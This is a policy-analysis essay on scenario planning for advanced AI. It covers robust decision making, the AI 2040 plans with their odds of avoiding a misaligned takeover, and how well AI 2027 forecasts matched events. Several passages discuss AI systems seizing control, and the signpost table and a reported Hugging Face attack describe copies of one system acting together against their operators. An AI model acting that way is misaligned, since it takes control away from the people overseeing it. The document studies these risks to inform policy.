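### Searching for the cases where a policy fails

A policy may do well in a typical many-systems future and badly in an unusual one. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described a way to look for such cases at RAND in 2003, which they called *robust decision making*. Applied to the mixture, it might work like this:

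1. The planners decide what counts as failure, such as a loss above 50.
2. They list the quantities they are unsure about and give each a range. The leading developer's lead might be anywhere from zero to three years, and inspectors might detect between 20 and 95 percent of large training runs.
3. A computer model calculates the loss for many combinations of these values.
4. The planners look for a few conditions that most of the failures have in common.
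5. They change the policy to deal with those conditions and run the cases again.

Benjamin Bryant and Lempert developed the fourth step in 2010 under the name *scenario discovery*. An algorithm searches for ranges of the uncertain quantities that contain many failures and few successes. Suppose the mixture fails in 200 of 1,000 cases. The algorithm finds that 180 cases have both a lead of more than a year and a detection rate below 50 percent, and that the mixture fails in 150 of them. Planners can then calculate

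coverage = 150 / 200 = 75% of all the failures

density = 150 / 180 ≈ 83% of the cases that meet the conditions

Broader conditions would usually raise coverage and lower density. Planners also want few conditions, because officials can remember "a long lead and weak inspection" but not a list of nine thresholds.

In this method, the scenarios come out of the analysis. British officials instead chose the five futures in their *AI 2030* scenarios first, as a stress test for policies. They could find out whether a policy failed in one of those five, but not whether it failed in a future between them. The Centre for Future Generations likewise offers its five scenarios for testing policies.

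The 200 failures do not mean that the mixture has a 20 percent chance of failing. The planners chose the cases to cover the possibilities, not in proportion to how likely they are. Probability comes in afterwards, with a narrower question. Suppose that with a long lead and weak inspection, the mixture loses 70 units and the limits lose 30, while otherwise the mixture loses 30 and the limits lose 40. If *q* is the probability of that combination, the limits are the better choice when

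70q + 30(1 − q) > 30q + 40(1 − q), or q > 0.2

Experts may find it easier to say whether a long lead with weak inspection is over 20 percent likely than to give a probability for "a single-agent future", which each may picture differently.

The method needs a model that can calculate losses, and running more cases will not reveal a disaster that the model leaves out. Models of a gradual loss of human control would be especially hard to check. Planners could still use rough models to find out which assumptions matter. For example, AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a 2026 post on further research, estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing power would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own development, by a factor of six. The 80 percent range is 3.5 to 8. To test an international agreement, planners could run a model with values across that range and different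 dates for the agreement's collapse, and see which combinations leave too little time for safety work.

### The plans in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published its own comparison of policies in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, make nearly all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario contrasts this plan with four alternatives. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, compared the plans in a supplement, "Comparing Possible Plans". *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an article that a Japanese consultancy produced with the help of AI, reports these figures from the supplement.

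| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified international slowdown with open research | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
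| C+ | Domestic regulation buys time | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading laboratory spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals that people did not intend seize control. Lifland's outcome figures are medians across better and worse versions of each plan, assuming the attempt starts in early 2029. The odds in the last column come from five of the authors. Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but was confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

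Lifland also compared the resources for safety work. Plan A would provide a million researcher-years, 5,000 times Plan D's 200, yet the chance of avoiding a takeover is less than three times as high under Plan A. He evidently expects much of the extra work to be of limited use, or some of the danger to remain however much work people do.

Most of Plan A's advantage comes from avoiding a takeover. If there is no takeover, the chance of a great future is roughly 58 percent under Plan A, 56 percent under C+ and 40 percent under D. These figures divide each plan's chance of a great future by its chance of avoiding a takeover, assuming that a great future requires avoiding one. A government worried mainly about harm that builds up among many systems would learn little from the two-point gap between Plan A and C+, even though Plan A is designed to let dozens of companies reach the frontier.

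### What favours Plan A

Lifland's table compares plans by criterion but doesn't separate the results by future. Each percentage averages over whether AI systems are easy to align with people's intentions, whether China cheats and how soon superintelligence is possible, so readers can't see in which futures Plan A does badly.

The authors' separate estimates partly make up for this, because each author in effect describes a different future. They put the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover at between 70 and 81 percent under Plan A and between 10 and 55 percent under Plan D, so every estimate for Plan A is higher than every estimate for Plan D. For the scenario's version of Plan C, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo put the risk of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70 percent, but Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 20 percent. Greenblatt's figure implies about an 80 percent chance of avoiding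 a takeover, which is similar to the authors' figures for Plan A. Someone who shared his view would need another reason to prefer Plan A, such as the danger that a president or a company director could use a superintelligence to take power.

Plan A also includes something that the United States cannot choose, which is China's agreement. In a table of policies and futures, "propose a slowdown" would be a row, while "China accepts" and "China refuses" would be columns. If the 72 percent figure applies only once there is a deal, as the plan's definition suggests, the value of proposing one depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose China has a 30 percent chance of accepting. Using Lifland's medians, the chance of avoiding a takeover is

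0.3 × 72% + 0.7 × 25% ≈ 39% if a refusal leads to Plan D

0.3 × 72% + 0.7 × 40% ≈ 50% if a refusal leads to Plan C

Going straight to Plan C would give 40 percent, so the proposal is worth making if the government has prepared a good fallback, and slightly worse than Plan C if it hasn't.

Greenblatt (2025) used similar letters in an earlier scheme, with takeover risks ranging from 7 percent for his Plan A to 75 percent for Plan E. Those plans differed in how much support safety work had, from strong international cooperation down to almost no dedicated effort. A small safety team inside a company cannot choose strong international cooperation and can only work out what to do with the support it has.

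The same problem affects anyone deciding which plan to campaign for. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the overall chance of a takeover by 0.47 points, while moving four points from Plan D to Plan C would reduce it by 0.6 points. A campaigner who found Plan C at least four times as easy to promote should therefore choose it, even though Plan A is much better if it happens.

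The case for Plan A also relies on superintelligence being near. The plan assumes that AI companies will build smarter-than-human systems, probably within one to ten years. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, and says that people who reject that premise should oppose anything like it. If superintelligence is many decades away, the world would bear the burden of inspections and delays for little benefit. Some early steps would be much less burdensome. According to Hamamoto, the plan's near-term recommendations include tracking AI chips, enforcing existing export controls and researching ways to verify an agreement. A government unsure about superintelligence could take those steps and put off the decision about a slowdown.

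Finally, the people comparing the plans worked out their own, Plan A, in far more detail than the others. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) says that nobody has publicly developed a rival plan in nearly as much depth, which makes the rivals harder to assess. Since detail makes a future easier to imagine, this could inflate readers' confidence in Plan A. Its developers argue that the detail should instead lower confidence, because writing a detailed story in which a policy succeeds exposes difficulties that its supporters would rather not mention. Both effects are plausible. A fair test would be for supporters of Plan C to write an equally detailed story of their plan succeeding, and for independent experts to rate both.

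### A slowdown or a halt

The comparison has no figures for Plan S, the alternative the authors find most attractive, in which governments stop all progress at the frontier for at least a few years. The authors think it might be better than Plan A but expect that a halt would eventually collapse. They say the choice depends on how long an agreement between the United States and China would last and how hard it is to align AI with people's intentions. A table comparing the plans could use those two uncertainties as its columns.

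If the agreement lasted, Plan S would be simpler because regulators would only have to stop new development, while under Plan A they would have to judge repeatedly whether a more capable system was safe. If the agreement collapsed, the authors believe Plan A would leave the world better prepared, because researchers would have spent the preceding years doing safety work with more capable AI.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* disputes that last point. Plan A slows software progress while the world keeps building computing power. If the controls failed, developers could use that computing power for AI research, and the intelligence explosion would be much faster. The collapse would be worse if the world had built more computing power. The proposed safeguard is for each country to put new datacentres where the other could seize them or force their destruction. Larsen also suggests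 exploring a version of Plan A that limits computing power instead of algorithms.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, expects alignment to be so hard that people working on it with AI would probably reach wrong answers. He favours Plan S but thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch. If he is right about the switch, Plan A's regret in the "alignment is very hard" column is smaller than it would be if governments had to stick with that plan.

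Past agreements give little guidance on how long this one would last. Hamamoto reports two examples from the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2040*. American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons held for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

### When the list decides the winner

Adding a policy that nobody would choose can change how the other policies rank by regret, but not how they rank by expected loss. Suppose someone adds a complete halt to AI development to the first table, with a loss of 0 in the single-agent future and 100 in the many-systems future. Its largest regret is 80, so nobody using the regret rule would choose it. But it reduces the lowest loss in the single-agent future from 20 to 0, which raises the mixture's largest regret from 20 to 40. The limits' largest regret is still 40, so the two policies now tie, even though their losses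 haven't changed.

Adding a future can change the choice too. Suppose one developer runs millions of agents that secretly cooperate. The loss would be 30 under the full limits, 85 under the rules and 80 under the mixture, whose weaker limits would fail. The largest regrets become 40 for the limits, 60 for the rules and 50 for the mixture, so the choice is now the limits, which have the lowest.

*AI 2040* shows how much including an ambitious option can change the regret assigned to other plans. On Lifland's figures, Plan C+'s chance of avoiding a takeover is 27 percentage points lower than that of the best plan, Plan A. If Plan A is impossible and planners remove it, C+ is only 5 points behind the new best, Plan B. A columnist in Semafor's *View* wrote that Plan A "reads a bit like a fairy tale" about world leaders setting aside politics and greed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan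 A*, Alexander defends the plan as meant to be a floor, so that people can ask whether a politician's proposal leads anywhere as good. An unlikely plan can serve that purpose, but it is a poor baseline for regret, because a government shouldn't regret failing to do what it could not have done.

Planners can limit the problem by including only policies that the government could carry out, then recalculating with each row and column left out in turn. If the same policy comes out best every time, the result depends little on the list. They can also ask opponents to add to the list. Larsen suggests further scenarios, including regulating AI at home before seeking an agreement abroad, treaties that limit the number of AI chips, and a single international project to develop frontier AI.

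### Robust or merely bland

Decision rules that reward consistency can favour policies that achieve little in any future. If voluntary guidelines that lose 45 in both futures replace the mixture in the first table, they have the smallest worst-case loss and the smallest maximum regret, 25. The regret rule would therefore select them, but no estimate of the probabilities could justify that choice, because for every value of *p* either the limits or the rules have a lower expected loss. When *p* is 0.4, for example, both have an expected loss of 44.

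A supporter of the guidelines could reply that they are only one unit worse at that point, and that they protect the government if its estimate of *p* is badly wrong. But if *p* is 0.9, the limits would lose 24 and the guidelines 45, so a government that chose the guidelines despite good evidence for a high *p* would lose much more.

The better reply is to improve the list of policies. The original mixture loses less than the guidelines in both futures, so putting it back in the table removes any reason to choose the guidelines. Robust decision making includes a step for revising the policy because the first version is rarely good enough. A bold policy can also be robust. Greenblatt argues, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that Plan A holds up reasonably well if governments carry it out only partly or badly, since verification and openness about research would help a lot. The authors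 think Plan B would be much easier to distort, because a government might carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

Another way to avoid blandness is to let the policy change as evidence comes in. A government could start with the mixture and bring in full limits if one developer's lead passed a year. If the change came in time, the loss in a single-agent future might fall from 40 to 28 without affecting the many-systems future. The AI Futures Project moved towards a staged approach in August 2026, when it said that it might be good to start with domestic regulation and then expand into international coordination. Hamamoto lists four tentative options for the first stage:

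- A temporary pause on improving the most capable systems.
- Minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for safety work, such as 70 and 25 percent.
- A rule that companies may automate AI research only with older models, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce.

A staged policy works only if the warning comes early enough. In Plan D, AI automates coding in early 2030 and superintelligence arrives in early 2031. A government that waited for automated coding before drafting a law would have about a year to pass it, hire inspectors and stop the leading projects. It would do better to pass the law in advance and state in it which sign would bring the limits into force.

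## Checking scenarios against what happened

Before a government lets a warning sign trigger limits on AI, it should know how well earlier scenarios matched events. How to check scenarios depends on what the planners claimed. If they gave probabilities to mutually exclusive scenarios, readers can score those probabilities once one scenario has come true. If they told a single detailed story, readers can grade the claims that came with dates. If they called their scenarios merely plausible, readers can still check whether events fell outside the set and whether the scenarios changed anyone's decisions.

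### Scoring probabilities

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

B = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²

Here each *p* is the probability a forecaster gave to a scenario, and *o* is 1 for the scenario that happened and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that gave a probability of 1 to the wrong scenario scores 2.

Suppose an expert gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, close to the averages in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. If moderate progress is the best match in 2030, the expert scores

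(0.4 − 0)² + (0.45 − 1)² + (0.15 − 0)² = 0.485

If rapid progress is the best match, the score is 1.085. Someone who gave each scenario a third would score 0.667 either way.

Forecasters can't expect to do better by exaggerating. If an expert believes a many-systems future has a probability of 0.7 and reports that number, the score will be 0.18 if that future happens and 0.98 if it doesn't. The expected score is therefore 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Claiming certainty would score 0 if the future happens and 2 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is worse because lower scores are better.

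One score is weak evidence, since things with a probability of 15 percent sometimes happen. Nobody can score the Institute's three scenarios before the end of 2030, but the Institute can already compare its experts' median answers to other questions with what AI systems have done since. In 2026, it concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was probably underestimating progress.

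Medians need a different test from the Brier score. If a panel is well calibrated, about half the outcomes should exceed its medians. With ten independent questions, at least nine outcomes would exceed the medians by chance only about 1 percent of the time. But AI benchmarks are not independent. One unusually good model can push up the results on all ten, which could make a panel look badly biased.

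Other forecasters have overestimated some measures of AI progress and underestimated others. Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 predicted a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, but the best system reached 81 percent. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response to the overshoot. It also points out that some people expect human-level AI to arrive late because they expect slow gains on benchmarks, while others expect fast gains but doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. Accurate benchmark forecasts from the second group would do little to show that they were right about the date.

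### The story told in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes enough claims with dates for readers to grade them one by one. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In 2025, OpenBrain builds the world's largest datacentres, and the first AI agents are impressive but unreliable. AI automates much of coding in early 2026, and the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

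The AI 2027 authors wrote their scenario one period at a time, then discarded it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, though they considered 2027 only the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, and their median dates were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vaguer claims would have been more likely to come true, but thinks working out specific ones is valuable even when each is unlikely.

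In an earlier scenario, written in August 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted language models that reason in written steps, wide-ranging American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of his mistakes. He expected the export controls to come in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda, which did not appear. People are more likely to remember a scenario that did well than the many that failed, so this record is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

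### The authors grade themselves

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimated a *pace of progress* for each measurable claim. For example, if a measure took ten months to reach the level the scenario had predicted after six and a half, its pace would be 65 percent, which was also roughly the overall result. Some of the claims it checked are listed below.

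| Claim | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 percent depends heavily on how the paper combines the predictions. It groups them into categories and averages those, which gives between 58 and 66 percent. Counting all 15 predictions equally would give a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The paper rejects that method because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which it considers a poorer guide to the pace of AI than what the systems can do.

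Even a single measure could receive two grades, depending on the curve used for comparison. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 66 percent of the pace shown in a graph published alongside the scenario. That graph contained an error, and growth was at 104 percent of the pace shown by a corrected curve.

To predict dates, the authors slowed the rest of the scenario to 65% of its original pace. In the scenario, the takeoff begins about 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would begin after about 32 months (21 / 0.65), at the end of 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes that events will follow the scenario at a different speed, so it can't show whether they will depart from it.

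In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent and used 75 percent as its working figure, which would put the automation of coding in mid-2027. Part of the increase came from dropping expired predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been surprisingly slow. The group also reported misses. China had not consolidated its AI projects, as far as the group could tell, and public attention to AI had not grown at all on the survey it had chosen.

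For a government deciding whether to prepare for one dominant system or many, the mistake about OpenBrain's lead matters more than the pace. A company nine months ahead might keep its rivals from catching up, but one a few weeks ahead probably can't. The authors graded the lead separately from the measurable claims, so it did not affect the 65 percent figure.

According to an August clarification, the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them harder to check. If governments or companies slow AI down and coding automation arrives in 2031, the late date won't count against the forecast unless someone can estimate how much of the delay the slowdown caused.

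### What other people found

Outsiders have mostly agreed that the early part of the AI 2027 scenario held up well. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that events were about one month behind the scenario's claims for mid-2025. FutureSearch's review (2026) is stronger evidence, because its forecasters had studied the AI 2027 authors' models before publication and expected slower progress. A year later, they found many specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. They also noted that the AI 2027 authors moved their forecasts towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, then back in early 2026.

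*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), whose creator has no connection with the scenario's authors, followed 53 predictions for a year. In April 2026, 14 were confirmed, 3 were ahead of schedule, 10 were on track, 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. Its headline figure is that 27 of the 53, or 51 percent, were at least on track. That share rises to 61 percent without the predictions that were not yet testable, and to 87 percent without the emerging ones as well. The tracker is only partly independent, since its creator used the AI Futures Project's own grading as one reference point.

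The tracker shows that most predictions about capabilities ran behind the scenario's schedule while several about security ran ahead of it, a difference that an average pace would hide. For example, the scenario has an AI system become a very strong hacker in early 2027. About a year before that, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

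Second Thoughts (2026) objected that, despite the 65 percent figure, progress was only 17 percent of the predicted pace on the most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had since lowered their estimate of where this measure started. Suppose they first estimated a speed-up of 1.3 times in April 2025 and expected 1.6 a year later, but now think it rose from 1.05 to 1.35. The growth is 0.3 in both cases, but measured from the original starting point it is only 0.05, or 17 percent of what they expected. His reply is reasonable about the rate of growth, but the lower level still means that AI has further to go before it can automate research.

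A reader of Second Thoughts made a deeper objection, that *AI 2027* combines two stories. AI improves fairly steadily until early 2027, then suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions about the steady part are weak evidence for the sudden part if people who doubt the sudden part expected much the same in 2025 and 2026. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff gave each early claim an 80 percent chance of coming true, and doubters gave it 70 percent. Each claim that came true would multiply the odds of a fast takeoff by 0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 1.14, and each failure would multiply them by 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67, so it would take about three successes to offset one failure. Some of the claims graded as accurate were already true when *AI 2027* came out, as its authors admit, and those claims don't change the odds.

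*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that forecast artificial general intelligence by 2027. It states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes the verdicts easier to challenge. It found three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. Both the 2024 essay and *AI 2027* therefore overestimated how far the leaders would pull ahead of everyone else. Two forecasts are too few to establish a bias, and both may yet prove right about later years, but their shared error is relevant to anyone using such scenarios to judge the chance of a dominant system.

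State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) explains the rules for its annual list of forecasts. Each forecast must name an event, a threshold and a deadline, and nobody may edit the wording after publication. The team grades its own forecasts and warns readers to be suspicious of partial hits. The 2026 edition recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the success rate is 20 percent if partial hits count for nothing and 70 percent if they count in full.

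### What the British scenarios had missed

Scenarios without likelihoods can't be given a Brier score, and the British futures for 2030 contain no dated claims to grade. But GO-Science has published a comparison of its 2026 scenarios with its 2023 set, which shows what its team thought needed correcting.

| 2026 scenario | Closest earlier scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Adoption falls from 2 to 1, and firms find new uses for existing systems |
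| Open Frontier | AI Wild West | Capability falls from 3 to 1, and open models bring more opportunities |
| Augmented Growth | None | AI is highly capable but has not replaced most workers |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | AI on a Knife Edge | Security falls from 4 to 1, and cooperation from 2 to 1 |

The slowest scenarios most clearly understated AI progress. GO-Science no longer thinks AI is likely to disappoint conclusively, even if the greatest capabilities take longer to arrive. It cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025. *Open Frontier* now counts as a slowdown for the same reason.

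The earlier set also lacked a future in which very capable AI mostly works alongside people, a gap that *Augmented Growth* fills. Officials who tested employment policies only against the old set could have missed that a policy would fail if jobs changed instead of disappearing.

Other changes corrected the scenarios' internal logic and had little to do with events. Widespread job losses require many firms to adopt AI, so an adoption score of 3 had never fitted *AI Disrupts the Workforce*. The security score for *Take-Off* fell partly because the scenario merged two earlier ones. Readers who treated every revised score as a failed prediction would therefore judge the first set too harshly.

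It is hard to tell whether events fell outside a set of scenarios. GO-Science allows for a future that mixes its five scenarios, and almost any outcome can be described as such a mixture. Planners could make their sets easier to test by publishing a list of events that no scenario allows for, such as a worldwide halt to frontier development by 2028. If one of those events occurred, everyone could agree that the set had been too narrow.

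### Signposts

A *signpost* is an observable event that would shift weight from one scenario to another. *AI 2027* uses four kinds: how much AI speeds up coding and research, the revenue and value of AI companies, the length of coding task AI can complete, and other benchmarks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds that clearly faster-than-exponential growth in task length would be a reason to expect full automation much sooner.

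A signpost is useful only if people can measure it. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at leading companies twice as fast, and that the part of this multiplier above 1 was doubling every five months. At that rate, coding would be three times as fast as without AI in January 2027 and five times as fast in June, so a multiplier still near two in June would be strong evidence against the forecast. But estimates of the current multiplier already differ widely. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low, while a survey of Anthropic's own staff found 4. With estimates this far apart, supporters and critics of the forecast could both claim to have been right.

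All these signposts concern speed, so a government could not use them to judge whether one system or many will come to shape events. The signposts below are proposals for that purpose, and their thresholds are illustrative.

| What to observe | Sign of a single-agent future | Sign of a many-systems future |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the leading developer and the next | More than a year | Under three months |
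| Delay between a company's internal use of its best model and its release | More than six months | A few weeks |
| Causes of serious incidents | One system, or copies of it, acting together against its operators | Systems from different developers setting one another off |
| Dependence of essential services | They would stop without one particular system | They could change supplier within weeks |

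Early readings are mixed. The AI Futures Project estimated that the top American companies were no more than two months apart in early 2026. It dates the internal deployment of Claude Mythos Preview to 24 February and its announcement to 7 April, six weeks later. Both the gap and the delay point towards many systems. But the attack on Hugging Face, in which many agents from one developer acted together, is closer to the single-agent column, and a government that watched only the gap between developers would have missed it.

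The absence of a sign is evidence too, though usually weaker. Suppose planners give a single-agent future a probability of 0.3. They think one developer would be more than a year ahead by the end of 2027 with a probability of 0.5 if that future is coming, and 0.1 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to about 0.68 if the gap appears. If the date passes without it, the probability falls only to

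(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.19

Planners who then also saw long release delays should not multiply the two effects as if they were independent. A company that is far ahead can risk holding its models back, so both signs may have the same cause.

Signposts may also fail when they are needed most. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of the year about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. If a dominant system emerged from a close race within weeks, the gap between developers would look reassuringly small until shortly before then.

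### Do the exercises improve decisions?

Working through scenarios could leave officials better prepared, even if every scenario turned out to be wrong, if it exposed a weakness in their plans. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios and that the set is in regular demand. This shows that officials find the scenarios useful, but they might have made the same decisions without them.

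Tetlock's experiment measured how scenario exercises affected experts' probability estimates, not their decisions. The exercises could improve policies even while making the estimates less coherent. For example, experts might overestimate the chance of an unlikely disaster but find a cheap way to prevent it.

A direct test would assign teams of officials at random. Half would work through a set of scenarios, and the others would spend the same hours discussing a single forecast. Each team would then write a plan, and judges who didn't know which group it came from would score it against several futures that neither group had seen. The usual measure of the effect is

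d = (average score with scenarios − average score without) / standard deviation

If the averages were 62 and 58 and the standard deviation was 10, *d* would be 0.4. With 30 teams in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.5, so even this worthwhile improvement could be due to chance. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 98 teams in each group. Detecting an effect half as large would require about 392 per group.

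Few governments could spare that many teams, but they could pool results from exercises they already run. Each team would write down its preferred policy and its reasons before and after the exercise, which would show how often scenarios change decisions. The governments would still need comparison teams and judges to find out whether the changes were improvements, because a vivid story about an AI takeover can persuade officials to abandon a good plan as easily as a bad one.
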